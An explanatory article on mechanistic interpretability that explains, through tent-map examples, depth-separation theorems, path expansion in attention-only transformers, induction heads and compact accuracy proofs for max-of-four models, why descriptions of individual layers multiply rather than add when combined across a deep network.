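# Why explaining one layer does not add up to explaining a deep network

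## What a layer explanation leaves out, and why depth makes it grow

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. Researchers try to recover a description that a person can follow. They have had real success with single layers and small groups of parts, but not with whole deep networks. Part of the reason is that when someone joins the descriptions of many layers, the number of combinations to describe can multiply with each layer instead of adding up.

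### Layers, the residual stream and features

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each layer consists of neurons, which add up their inputs with fixed weights and pass the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Theorists mostly work with the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinearity, depth would add nothing, because a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

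Language models such as Claude are transformers, which alternate attention layers with MLP layers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model keeps a running vector for each token. Attention layers contain several attention heads, which copy information from one token's vector to another's. MLP layers then process each token's vector separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the initial vector plus everything earlier layers added.

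Layers read from the residual stream and write to it by matrix multiplication, so multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of any later layer gives the direct effect of the first on the second. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. A transformer with 50 layers has 1,225 direct connections between layers, because every layer connects directly to every later one, whereas a plain chain of 50 layers has 49. The stream also has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that use it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of 50, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber those dimensions by a hundred to one, and their results have to pass through the stream to just as many neurons in later layers.

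A single neuron is sometimes the natural unit of explanation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves at a particular angle, and others that detect dog heads facing left. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Because of such "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several different things, researchers prefer to speak of features. A feature is a direction or unit inside a network that stands for something a person can name, and a direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons.

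Superposition is the suspected cause of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions fits only *n* perpendicular directions but exponentially many almost perpendicular ones, and the overlap does little harm while the features seldom occur together. In InceptionV1, one layer has a clean car detector, and the next spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways.

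### The hope that parts would add up

A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that carries out a computation. There is good evidence that people can understand small circuits. Olah and colleagues gave seven separate lines of argument for the curve detectors. The last is hard to dismiss because they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of the circuit, and the result closely mimicked the trained neurons.

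Olah and colleagues began with small circuits because claims about a whole network's behaviour are hard to make precise and harder to refute, whereas anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit its weights. They conceded that this rigour limits scope. Their curve circuit spans two layers and their dog-head circuit four. The programme therefore rested on the hope, which they stated openly, that with enough effort "statements about model behavior could be broken down into statements about circuits", so that understanding enough circuits would lead to understanding the network.

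The same essay warns that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections. Adding a third such neuron to the chain makes 125 routes through it. Superposition makes this worse but doesn't cause it, since routes multiply even in a network where every quantity has a clear meaning.

### Folding a line ten times

The tent map, T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) for x between 0 and 1, is a layer of two neurons. When x is below 1/2, the second neuron outputs zero and T(x) = 2x. When x is above 1/2, both neurons are active and T(x) = 2x − 4x + 2 = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint, then falls back to 0. The layer folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its original length, and this description is a complete explanation of that one layer.

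Feeding the output into a second, identical layer gives a graph with four straight pieces: 4x up to x = 1/4, then 2 − 4x up to 1/2, then 4x − 2 up to 3/4, then 4 − 4x. A third layer makes eight. The count doubles each time because every straight piece of the old graph covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the next layer turns it into a full tent with two pieces. Ten copies in sequence use 20 neurons and produce 1,024 straight pieces.

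The same function can be described in a single step instead of a sequence, as a network with one hidden layer (one layer of neurons between input and output). Each ReLU neuron adds at most one bend to the graph. The 1,024 pieces meet at 1,023 bends, so the network needs at least 1,023 neurons.

| Copies of the tent map | Neurons, keeping the steps | Straight pieces | Neurons in one hidden layer, at least |
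|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |

Yet the rule "apply the tent map ten times" fits on one line and is easy to use. For x = 0.3, the layers output 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and so on, and the tenth outputs 0.8. A table of the straight pieces gives the same answer in its 308th row, where the formula is 308 − 1,024x, but that row doesn't show the folding that produced it.

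In every layer, the first neuron is always active, while the second is active only when that layer's input exceeds 1/2. Across ten layers, the second neurons have 2¹⁰ possible on-off settings, which give the 1,024 rows. Every setting occurs for some x, and each produces its own straight piece. Flattening the computation means replacing its sequence of steps with one direct description of output in terms of input, which requires writing out a formula for every setting. That description can be exponentially longer than one that keeps the steps.

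The example is easier to explain than a real network for two reasons. Its ten layers are identical, so one line describes them all, though ten different layers would still need only ten lines. More importantly, a single number with an obvious meaning passes from each layer to the next. In a transformer, thousands of numbers pass between layers, probably with features in superposition, and someone has to find those features before there are any steps worth keeping.

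### How general the example is

A small shallow network cannot even approximate the sawtooth closely. Telgarsky (2016) proved in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* that for every whole number *k* there is a ReLU network with 2*k*³ + 8 layers and 3*k*³ + 12 neurons whose output differs by at least 1/64 on average from that of any ReLU network with at most *k* layers and 2ᵏ neurons. By comparison, a function that outputs 1/2 everywhere differs from the sawtooth by 1/4 on average. For *k* = 20, the deep network has 24,012 neurons, and no network with at most 20 layers and about a million neurons can get closer to it than 1/64 on average.

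The proof counts how often a function crosses the height 1/2. Adding neurons to a layer adds crossings, while composing layers multiplies them, so the number of layers appears in the exponent of Telgarsky's bound and the number of neurons only in the base. A function with few crossings stays on one side of 1/2 while the sawtooth goes up and down many times, so it is on the wrong side about half the time over those stretches. Computer scientists had long known similar results for Boolean circuits, and *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) discusses the parallel.

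Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved that some functions a small three-layer network can approximate would require a two-layer network whose width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. These functions are much less jagged than Telgarsky's, whose steepness grows exponentially with depth.

### Finding the small circuit

An explanation that keeps the steps must still select among them. A printout of all the weights preserves every step but explains nothing. Researchers want a small circuit that produces the network's behavior, and *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to find one in an MLP.

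Adolfi and colleagues study sufficient circuits. A sufficient circuit is a subset of neurons that still reproduces the network's output when all the others are deleted. The whole network trivially qualifies, so the question is whether a sufficient circuit of at most a given size exists. For a single known input, this problem is NP-complete, so no method can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP. If the circuit must match the network on all possible inputs, the problem is harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), because checking a candidate now means ruling out a disagreement on any input. The researchers also tried five notions of approximation for finding a nearly smallest circuit, and the problem stayed intractable under all of them.

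Finding a circuit remains hard even when the network is shallow, which Adolfi and colleagues call counterintuitive. This obstacle is separate from the one Telgarsky's theorem describes, which is that a flattened description may be enormous. Even where a compact circuit exists, finding it may take too long to be practical.

A weaker kind of circuit, called quasi-minimal, is easy to find. It is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, though it may also contain any number of useless ones. For a given input, a researcher can find one by deleting neurons from the full network one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last neuron deleted. Popular search procedures work much like this, removing one component at a time whenever the damage is small. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why, in experiments, such procedures often return circuits that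 contain superfluous parts and fail on inputs other than those the researchers tested.

### Worst cases and trained networks

These results all describe the worst case and are easy to overinterpret. Telgarsky's theorem shows that depth is exponentially more efficient for "some explicit functions", in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of the result. The network in the *k* = 20 example has 16,008 layers, while GPT-3 has 96. Depth helps with functions that have the right repeated structure, but Telgarsky also proved that networks of a given size, including deep ones, do badly on most random labellings of a moderately large set of points.

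*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) proves that standard training algorithms cannot learn functions with a strong separation between deep and shallow networks, including a version of Telgarsky's sawtooth, even when the network being trained is deep enough to represent them. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce the extreme sawtooth, and the functions it does produce may be far easier to approximate with a shallow network.

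Theory doesn't guarantee that the functions a trained network computes will flatten well, either. For well-behaved functions, which one would hope a trained network computes, *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) showed that proving a similar separation beyond a small fixed depth would require new lower bounds for threshold circuits, which would run into a known barrier in complexity theory. The lack of a proof is therefore only weak evidence that these functions flatten well.

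Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks might have some structure that makes circuit discovery easy, but they judge that the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also note that researchers can translate the single-input version of the problem into Boolean satisfiability and use solvers that often do well on problems that are hard in theory.

The worst cases show that no flattening method can guarantee a small result for every network, and that no fast search can guarantee finding the smallest circuit unless P = NP. A method that works must therefore rely on some property of the particular networks it works on. Whether that property is present, and how far it extends, has to be measured.

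### What can grow, and what would count as success

Three things can grow as someone joins descriptions of successive layers. Paths multiply, because a signal can pass through or skip the components of each layer on its way to the output. Interactions multiply where layers take products of features, since each further layer can double the degree of the polynomial that links output to input. Errors can compound, because a slightly wrong description of one layer leads to a slightly wrong input for the next. In the ten-layer tent network, an error of 0.0001 in the first layer's output can become an error of 0.05 in the final output.

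A method can keep one of these small while another grows large, so it helps to define a successful explanation of a whole network in advance. The field has no agreed standard. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging interpretability claims in general, including completeness, causal validity and usefulness to people. Judging an end-to-end explanation is a narrower task, and four tests are enough for it.

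The account must cover every step from input to output, which for a language model means from the tokens to the prediction. The curve circuit doesn't meet this requirement, and neither do most well-known circuits, though few of their discoverers claimed that they did.

A layer explanation must also come with a stated range of inputs over which it holds. Adolfi and colleagues distinguish local circuits, which match the network on a finite set of known inputs, from global circuits, which match it on all inputs. Most practical accounts fall somewhere between, and a circuit that suffices on the test examples may miss edge cases or backup routes. For the tent map, "fold the interval in half" is exactly right for inputs between 0 and 1, but it fails at x = 1.5, where the first layer outputs −1 and every later layer outputs 0.

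Within that range, measuring the account's accuracy means checking its intermediate steps as well as its outputs. The shallow version of the sawtooth, with its thousand-odd neurons, can agree with the ten-layer network on every input while sharing none of its intermediate steps. If the deep network's third-layer output is set to 0.5, the ten-fold rule correctly predicts a final output of 0, but the shallow network has no corresponding quantity to set. The shallow network therefore lacks mechanistic faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation uses the same intermediate steps as the network it explains. Researchers test for faithfulness in trained models with interchange interventions, which swap internal activity between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. They also use causal scrubbing, which replaces internal activity with activity from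 other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

An explanation that passes such tests once may still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023, a second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete.

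Finally, the account must be small enough to check. Otherwise the complete list of weights would qualify, because it runs from input to output, holds everywhere and is perfectly accurate under any intervention. "Small enough" is vague. A program can verify a table of 1,024 rows instantly, but 30 tent layers, with 60 neurons between them, would need a table of more than a billion rows. One way to make the condition more concrete is a test that Barez and colleagues suggest, which checks whether people given the explanation predict the network's behaviour on new inputs better than people without it. Dropping weak connections makes an account smaller but less accurate, so a figure for either size or accuracy means little without the other.

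## Attention-only transformers: counting every path from input to output

The number of paths from input to output in a transformer grows quickly as layers are added, which is a problem for anyone trying to explain the whole model. Elhage and colleagues were the first to treat this problem carefully, in 2021. They trained small models with zero, one or two attention layers and no MLP layers, typically with 12 heads per layer and 64 dimensions per head. Their equations also ignore biases and layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each layer. What remains is almost entirely matrix multiplication, so one can write down and count every path.

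### Where a head looks and what it moves

An attention head turns each token's vector in the residual stream into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head computes attention scores, which are the dot products of that token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives positive weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The head uses these weights to average the values, and an output matrix maps the average back into the residual stream.

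The query and key matrices affect the result only through their product, and the same is true of the value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues therefore split each head into two circuits. The QK circuit scores each pair of tokens, which determines which tokens the head attends to. The OV circuit determines how a token changes the model's prediction if the head attends to it.

Softmax stops an attention-only transformer from being one large matrix product, and Elhage and colleagues get around this by freezing the attention patterns. They run the model on a text, record every pattern, and run it again using the recorded patterns. In the second run, each head takes a fixed weighted average of its inputs and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, so the logits (the model's scores for each possible next token) are a linear function of the input tokens. But this function applies only to that text,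 and it doesn't explain why the heads attended to the tokens they did. Anthropic's later attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku also rely on frozen attention patterns.

### Multiplying out one layer

Let E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and U the matrix that turns final vectors into logits. With attention frozen, the heads are linear operations h₁ to h₁₂, and a one-layer model computes

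U(1 + h₁ + … + h₁₂)E = UE + Uh₁E + … + Uh₁₂E.

The 1 stands for the residual stream carrying a vector past the layer unchanged. The left side is a product with one factor per stage of the model, and the right side is a sum with one term per path from input to output, 13 in all. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion.

Each term has a readable meaning. The direct path UE can only use the current token to predict the next one, so it learns pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". A head's term involves three tokens: an earlier one that the head attends to, the current one, and the one whose probability changes. For example, an earlier "keep" and a current "in" make "mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues call these triples skip-trigrams and could read them from the weights. They also found mistakes this way. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must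 also promote "keep … in bay", because its QK circuit does not depend on the predicted word and its OV circuit does not depend on the current one.

The problem is the size of the tables. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded OV matrix of a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. Expanding both circuits of all 12 heads, plus the direct path, gives 62.5 billion entries for a one-layer model with roughly 79 million weights. Multiplying out makes the description nearly 800 times larger.

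Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a large database and what it means to query it. They think no "algorithmic mystery" remains, but they acknowledge that there is "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head". Although their account follows the model's own steps from input to output, it is still too large to check by reading.

Even the claim that no mystery remains is a little strong. Attention weights add up to one, so each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores. If a token has a score of 2 and the only other token has a score of 0, the first token gets 88% of the attention. If the other token's score is 5, the first gets 5%, even though its own entries in both tables haven't changed. The effect of an entry therefore depends on the rest of the text, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in an aside. Neel Nanda,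 one of the paper's main authors, later wrote in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* that the paper "somewhat overstates" how fully anyone can understand tiny attention-only transformers.

### Two layers and twelve

A second layer with heads g₁ to g₁₂ adds another factor:

U(1 + g₁ + … + g₁₂)(1 + h₁ + … + h₁₂)E.

Multiplying this out gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One is the direct path, 24 pass through a single head, and 144 pass through a head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call the pairs virtual attention heads, because each pair behaves like a single head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. If both heads attend one token back, the virtual head attends two tokens back. A pair might attend to something like the subject of the previous clause,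 which neither head could do alone.

With H heads in each of L layers there are (1 + H)ᴸ paths, which for 12 heads and 12 layers is about 2.3 × 10¹³. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) had derived the same decomposition nine months earlier in *Attention is not all you need*, while studying what attention networks can express. They sort the paths by length, the number of heads a path passes through. With 12 layers of 12 heads, about three quarters of the paths pass through 11 or 12 heads, and only 9,649 pass through two or fewer. If the long paths contributed little, someone could drop nearly all of them and keep a long but manageable list. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) likens the expansion to perturbation theory in physics, where a calculation starts from a simple case and adds successive corrections, which only helps when the later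 corrections are small.

### Attention scores expand on both sides

So far the attention patterns have been frozen. Explaining them too requires expanding the attention scores, where the number of terms grows faster. A score depends on two vectors from the residual stream, one on the query side and one on the key side. By the second layer, each vector is a sum of 13 terms (the original token plus the outputs of 12 heads). Their product has 13 × 13 = 169 terms for each second-layer head, or 2,028 for the whole layer.

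| Layers, with 12 heads each | Paths to the output | Of these, through at most two heads | Terms in one last-layer attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| 3 | 2,197 | 469 | 28,561 |
| 6 | 4.8 million | 2,233 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 12 | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 9,649 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |

The last column still assumes frozen patterns in all earlier layers, and explaining those patterns would require further expansions. A list of terms in the score also does not translate into a list of terms in the pattern. Softmax exponentiates the score, so contributions that add in the score multiply in the pattern.

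An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways. In V-composition, it changes the information the later head moves, which creates a virtual attention head. In K-composition it changes the later head's keys, and in Q-composition its queries, so both change which positions the later head attends to. Virtual heads appear as separate terms in the expansion of the logits, but K- and Q-composition don't, because their effects are already included in the attention patterns.

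### Induction heads

The paper's best-known result is a mechanism built from K-composition. For example, a passage might mention "Dursley", which the model reads as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When the passage later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the model has to predict the next token.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At the first "ley", it writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "urs". In the second layer, a head at the second "urs" forms a query from that token and compares it with keys that contain the information the first-layer head wrote. The best match is at "ley", because the token before it was "urs". The second-layer head attends there, and its OV circuit copies "ley" into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues call this second-layer head an induction head. It continues a repeated sequence without having learned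 anything about the particular tokens.

Neither layer contains this mechanism by itself. The first-layer head only moves information forward by one token, and studying that head alone doesn't show what the information is for. The second-layer head's QK circuit doesn't reveal the mechanism either when applied to the raw tokens, because the match depends on what the first-layer head has added to the keys. Even perfect separate descriptions of the two layers would miss the most useful thing the model does.

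To check their account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, although ordinary word statistics were no help. A software bug had corrupted the original diagram of which heads compose. The corrected version showed more complicated wiring, in which two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

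### Measuring which paths matter

Elhage and colleagues saw little V-composition in their two-layer model, but 144 weak terms could still add up to something. Computing them one by one would be slow, and exponentially slower in deeper models. They found a procedure that measures all paths of a given length together:

1. Run the model normally and save the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced into place. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream instead. Only the direct path reaches the logits, and the resulting loss (the model's prediction error) shows how well it does alone.
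3. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in the previous run and saving the new ones. This lets through paths with at most one head.
4. Repeat, allowing one more head each time.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the contribution of paths of that length. A 12-layer model would need 14 runs. In the two-layer model, the 144 virtual heads had "a pretty small marginal effect", so Elhage and colleagues concluded that one could set them aside and focus on the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer.

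This simplifies the analysis less than it seems to, because the procedure uses attention patterns from the intact model. A path through one induction head therefore still benefits from the previous-token head, which determines where the induction head attends. The experiment shows that V-composition is unimportant in this model but, as Elhage and colleagues stress, it does not test Q- or K-composition.

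In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the textbook explanation of induction heads, in which the heads' values and queries come from the tokens alone and their keys come from the previous-token head. They used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, and texts ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. Feeding unrelated text to the two induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then measured how much of that increase they could reverse by giving the heads the correct text only along the paths that the explanation requires.

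Restricting only the values in this way recovered 90% of the gap, restricting only the keys 79%, and restricting only the queries 51%. Applying all three restrictions together recovered 35%. The induction heads also used information from other first-layer heads and from tokens further back. A refined account that included this information recovered 86%, while still treating much of the variation in first-layer attention as irrelevant. Another account recovered 91%, but it is less specific because it left four first-layer heads unrestricted.

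Multiplying 90%, 79% and 51% gives 36%, close to the 35% that the researchers measured. Multiplying also comes within two percentage points of the measured result for all four refinements they tried. This suggests that small omissions in separate parts of the account compounded, even in a two-layer model.

### What MLP layers break

Path expansion depends on each layer being linear once the attention patterns are fixed, and an MLP layer isn't linear. If one path sends 3 to a ReLU neuron and another sends −2, the neuron outputs 1. Processing the two signals separately and adding the results gives 3 + 0 = 3, so the output can't be a sum over independent paths. Expansion still works from the input to the first MLP layer's neurons, and from the last MLP layer to the logits, but not through the layers in between. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and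 colleagues estimate that one can understand less than the remaining third without accounting for MLP layers, because many attention heads interact with them.

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends the expansion to nonlinear layers. It replaces each layer's response to a sum of signals with a weighted mix of Taylor-style approximations, one for each signal. If each attention or MLP layer counts as one block, a network with L blocks expands into 2ᴸ paths plus a remainder. A model with 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers has about 16.8 million paths. The remainder does not necessarily shrink as the approximations become more detailed, so the method rewrites the network but does not guarantee that the readable part is most of it.

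In practice, they studied only very short paths in models with 7 billion parameters. One path ran through a single MLP layer of OLMo-7B and promoted the ending "-ing". When they checked individual components by removing them, the effects varied widely. Removing one MLP layer from Llama-2-7B lowered the scores of the endings they had linked to it by about 10 and 12, whereas removing any one of four attention heads from OLMo-7B lowered the relevant score by between 0.0001 and 0.157.

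### Dropping paths in deeper models

The evidence since 2021 comes from particular tasks and prompts. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a two-layer model's overall performance remains without its long paths, but none of the studies below does this for a deep language model.

The closest experiment is by Dong and colleagues, who trained six-layer attention networks with two or three heads per layer to memorise random labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set. They then randomly sampled paths of one length and used only their combined output. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 80%, 60% and 65% respectively on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. A plausible reason is that each attention pattern averages over tokens, so a long chain of them takes averages of averages, and the tokens' vectors become more and more alike. But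 these were toy tasks, and a short path through a late head still uses an attention pattern that the whole network helped to compute.

For models with MLP layers, researchers mostly search for important paths instead of expanding everything. Many use path patching, which replaces the values along chosen paths with values from a different text and measures how much the output changes. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turns this method into a formal test of the claim that certain paths don't matter. *Observable Propagation* (2023) combines path patching with a greedy search that starts at the output, keeps the *k* most important connections, extends each backwards, and again keeps the best *k*. The amount of computation grows in proportion to path length instead of exponentially. However, the search can discard a path whose last step looks weak, and it cannot detect when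 many small paths matter together.

Another option is to list the connections between blocks rather than the paths they form. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this for a small model with two attention layers, counting 15 connections, or 23 after splitting each attention layer into its query, key and value steps. A model with 24 blocks would have 325 connections before splitting, compared with 16.8 million paths. The list is manageable, but it doesn't show which chains of connections carry a signal from input to output.

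Attention scores may be simpler than their expansion suggests. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) found that in GPT-2, given the right choice of directions, a few earlier heads typically account for most of a score. It showed this on one task, indirect object identification. The model reads about two named people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and has to supply the recipient's name.

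*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses the same task to test UNPACK, a method it applies to models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. UNPACK freezes the MLP neurons' activity as well as the attention patterns. It then works backwards from a prediction, dividing credit among earlier components in proportion to their contributions, and drops any path whose share falls below a small threshold. In 2023, Wang and colleagues mapped a 26-head circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. Across 100 prompts, UNPACK recovered three of that circuit's known connections at least 95% of the time, each through the correct query, key or value route.

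However, a path's credit can differ from its causal effect. In the ReLU example above, plain proportional division gives the first path a credit of 3, but removing that path lowers the output by only 1. UNPACK also assigned high credit to first-layer components on every prompt, with or without the task. Chen, Plaat and van Stein left the first-layer heads out when ranking connections in the circuit test. They could tell that the first layer was acting as a constant background only by comparing these results with results on prompts from which they had removed the task.

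## Max-of-K transformers: how errors compound when an explanation becomes a proof

Causal scrubbing and path patching test an explanation on sampled inputs, so they can miss rare inputs where the explanation fails. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test, which turns the explanation into a proof of a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A shorter proof indicates more understanding, and a tighter bound indicates a more faithful explanation.

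Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short and needs writing only once, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, without counting time spent studying the network.

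Proving a bound on a network's accuracy doesn't require understanding how the network works. Running it on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Running it on half the inputs and counting the rest as wrong takes half the computation and proves a lower bound of about half the true accuracy. An explanation has to improve on this trade-off between computation and the tightness of the bound.

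A proof has to allow for the worst possible values, rather than sampled ones, in the parts of the network that the explanation ignores. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, points out that the proof method can grade explanations from any source on accuracy and simplicity together. Causal scrubbing measures only accuracy. Gross told Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a 2025 podcast interview, that the whole network, used as its own explanation, passes causal scrubbing perfectly but doesn't shorten any proof.

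### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random starts to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, 32 dimensions and no MLP, so path expansion gives only two terms, the direct path and the path through the head. They wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on every model.

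The models answer 99.92% of sequences correctly on average, using a simple method. At the last position, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The direct path and the order of the numbers hardly affect the output.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, and a computer can run them all in a minute or two. Each extra number multiplies the work by at least 64, and ten numbers would give more than 10¹⁸ sequences.

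### One proof, step by step

The most instructive of the shorter proofs avoids this exponential growth with one fact about attention. Suppose the network is choosing between the right answer and one particular wrong answer. Let *d* be the direct path's contribution to the wrong answer's lead. Each token *x* adds *v*(*x*) to that lead, weighted by its share of the attention, which is proportional to exp(*a*(*x*)), where *a*(*x*) is its attention score. Ignoring the order of the tokens, the wrong answer's lead is

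d + Σ exp(a(x))·v(x) / Σ exp(a(x)).

Multiplying by the denominator doesn't change the sign, because the denominator is always positive. The result is Σ exp(a(x))·(d + v(x)), a sum with one term per token. The wrong answer scores lower than the correct one whenever this sum is negative.

Take the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30. Its sum is exactly the average of the sums for 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. If the network gets both of those sequences right, both sums are negative for every wrong answer, so the network must get the mixed sequence right too. The proof therefore only needs to test "pure" sequences, which contain the largest number, the final number and at most one other:

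1. Fix the largest number, the final number, and how many of the other three positions hold something smaller than the largest.
2. For each smaller number, test the sequence in which all those positions hold that number. Assume whichever order is worst for the network.
3. Count the smaller numbers that pass. The network gets every mixture of them right, so calculate how many sequences that covers.
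4. Add up the totals for all the choices in step 1 and divide by 16.8 million.

For example, suppose the largest number is 50, the final number is 30, and two of the other positions hold smaller numbers. There are 50 candidates to test, from 0 to 49. If they all pass, those 50 tests cover 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences.

This proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. It takes about 34 million operations, compared with 140 trillion for running the network on every sequence. The number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the number of inputs, so it is no longer exponential. According to Gross, this step requires only the insight that the network gets its answer by attending to a single token.

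To take less than cubic time, a proof cannot consider three numbers together. It has to split quantities that depend on three numbers into pieces that depend on two, and bound each piece separately. Suppose one piece contributes *y* and another contributes −*y*, where *y* is between 0 and 63. Their sum is always 0. But the first piece is lowest at *y* = 0 and the second at *y* = 63, so adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of −63, even though *y* cannot be 0 and 63 at once.

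Because of losses like this, one such proof guaranteed only 34.9%. Gross and colleagues raised the figure to 70.2% by moving the variation that two pieces share into one of them before taking minimums. This works only when the remaining piece hardly varies, and they knew which pieces hardly vary because they had studied the network.

They also found that proofs of the same length tended to be tighter for models whose attention scores more closely followed the rule that larger numbers score higher. This supports using tightness as a measure of faithfulness, although the relationship accounted for at most 41% of the variation between models.

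### Leftovers that cancel in practice

The models compute attention scores by multiplying four matrices: the embedding of the final token, the query matrix, the key matrix, and the embedding of the token the head might attend to. One pattern in the product, that larger numbers score higher, is about 600 times as strong as the next. To bound the rest of the product with little computation, Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each of the four matrices, which left what looked like random noise.

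These leftovers matter only if they can raise one token's attention score relative to another's. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides from a talk by Gross, compares four ways of finding the largest difference they can make between two tokens' scores in one model. The last column below shows each figure divided by √32, the scaling the model applies before softmax.

| Method | Largest difference | As an attention score |
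|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and measure exactly | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Multiply everything out and double the largest entry | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Multiply out only part of the product and bound the rest | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Bound the product matrix by matrix | 97 | 17 |

Neighbouring numbers differ in attention score by about 1.2 on average, so the real leftovers are usually too small to make the head attend more to 49 than to 50. Even the partial-product bound is just below 1.2. The matrix-by-matrix bound would let the leftovers outweigh a gap of about 14 between two numbers. Across all the models, replacing the partial-product bound with the matrix-by-matrix bound cut guaranteed accuracy from 67.5% to 31.6%. A more standard bound, based on the overall size of each matrix, gives 2,732 instead of 97.

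The bounds grow because they ignore signs. The sum of 100 numbers, each randomly 1 or −1, is typically about 10 away from zero, but a bound that ignores the signs is 100. If three 100-by-100 matrices of such numbers are multiplied, the entries of the product are typically about 100 in size, while the bound is 10,000. Each extra matrix makes the overestimate about ten times larger.

Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors. If the leftover errors followed a pattern, one could use it to write a short proof that they cancel. Without a pattern, the only known way to check whether they cancel is to do the multiplication that the short proof was meant to avoid.

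All of this happens inside one attention head in one layer. Gross told Filan that multiplying out the matrices doesn't take too much compute, even in large networks, but that when there are nonlinear functions between the matrices, a proof has to consider all the ways they might interact, which amounts to running the network on every input.

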